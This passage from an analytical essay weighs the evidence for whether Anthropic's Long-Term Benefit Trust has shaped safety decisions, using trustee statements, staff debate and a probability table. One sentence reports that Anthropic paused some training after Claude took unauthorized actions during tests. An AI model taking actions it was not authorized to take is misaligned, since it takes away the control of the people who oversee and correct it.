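The announcement is still somewhat puzzling because only five weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's registration statement as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. He also thought the filing understated the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

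Two events between the filing and the announcement could explain the difference. Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, and it completed the listing, so it no longer had to worry about scaring off buyers for the new shares. Lawyers also write registration statements cautiously, and executives may already have been considering a delay when they signed this one. The trustees may have pressed for a delay too, but the timing gives no particular reason to credit them.

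An earlier slowdown followed incidents during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and assigned pretraining researchers to safety and security tasks. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual job. The incidents are enough to explain that pause without any intervention by the trustees. Amodei said that no incident prompted the November delay, which makes it more plausible that a trustee, a director or a worried employee persuaded the company to wait.

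### What trustees and staff have said

Anthropic has claimed that the trust has provided "impartial oversight" since early in the company's history, but it gave no example of a decision that this oversight changed. The company has an interest in making the claim because the trust helps it win the confidence of customers, recruits and lawmakers.

The trustees' statements mostly date from their appointments and look forward. Ben Bernanke told Anthropic that he would "try to contribute in any way I can". Christopher Stubbs spoke of the hard questions he had faced as a teacher, and said that as a grandfather he wanted AI to benefit humanity in the long term. Kahn quoted Neil Buddy Shah, who as chair since 2023 knows more than anyone about what the trust has done, on Stubbs's experience of running large scientific projects. These statements do not show whether the trust has been effective, but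 they are no evidence that it is weak, because people joining an institution have little to report about its past.

An Anthropic employee made a more substantial case for the trust in an online discussion while version 2 of the RSP was in force. The employee argued that the trust's oversight could reasonably be called meaningful because the trustees could appoint a majority of the board, were consulted on changes to the RSP, and received reports on a model before the company moved forward with its release. The employee saw the trust as a backstop for the company's mission and did not expect it to manage daily business. Anthropic's staff usually own stock and have reason to think well of their employer, but this employee had also listed abolishing the trust without a good replacement as a reason to resign.

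All three points concern what the trustees were entitled to do. A critic in the same discussion accepted that the trust had strong formal powers, but thought the company's leaders had at least as much influence in practice over the choice of directors. The critic wanted trustees to work full-time and to have staff Anthropic could not fire. One of the employee's points no longer holds, since version 3.0 removed the right to see reports before a release.

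Amodei had an obvious opportunity to mention any case in which the trust had made a difference when he answered Calvin by listing safety measures that had cost Anthropic money over the previous year. These included strong filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz's summary of the list does not mention the trust. Amodei was defending the company's record rather than its governance, so he may have had no reason to say who suggested each measure.

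### How to read the silence

Trustees who wanted to influence a decision would have good reasons to do it privately. Executives accept advice more easily when they can present the result as their own idea, and a public dispute could reveal confidential details about a model. The trustees could also work through the board. According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee consisted in October of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust had chosen. They could question a release plan at length without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

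The trustees may also influence decisions without expressing an opinion. Karnofsky recalled that colleagues considering weakening a protection often remarked that they would have to explain the change in the next update to a published safety report, which staff had written partly for the board. People who expect to justify a decision to trustees may likewise decide more carefully, and there would then be no disagreement to record.

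However, a trust that did nothing would leave the same record. How much the silence should count against the trustees depends on how often an active trust would be noticed. Suppose an observer initially thinks the trust is equally likely to be active or passive. Suppose also that a passive trust never leaves a trace, and that an active one tries to influence all four decisions in the table at the start of this section. The percentages are invented.

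| Chance that an active trust leaves a public trace in each case | Chance of silence in all four cases | Observer's revised probability that the trust is active |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 45% |
| 20% | 41% | 29% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% |

Someone who expects almost complete secrecy should hardly change their mind, while someone who expects frequent leaks should conclude that the trust is probably passive. The calculation also treats the four cases as independent evidence. If one confidentiality rule explains the silence in all of them, they count for little more than one case, and the observer in the middle row should still put the probability at about 44%.

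If the trustees had changed a safety decision, the chance of public evidence would probably not be tiny. Hundreds of employees read the full Risk Reports, journalists cover Anthropic closely, and five trustees have left since 2023 and could have described a disagreement. Anthropic would also have something to gain from publicising such a case, because critics have been asking for evidence of the trustees' influence since 2024. But that would mean admitting that management had proposed something the trustees considered unsafe, and before the listing it might have worried investors. Former trustees may also have confidentiality obligations, and one of them is now an Anthropic executive.

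The silence is therefore moderate evidence that the trustees have not forced a major change against management's wishes, but much weaker evidence about whether they have improved decisions through questions and advice. Anthropic already describes each revision in its log of RSP updates, and could easily make the record more informative by adding whether the trustees supported the change, opposed it or had no common view.
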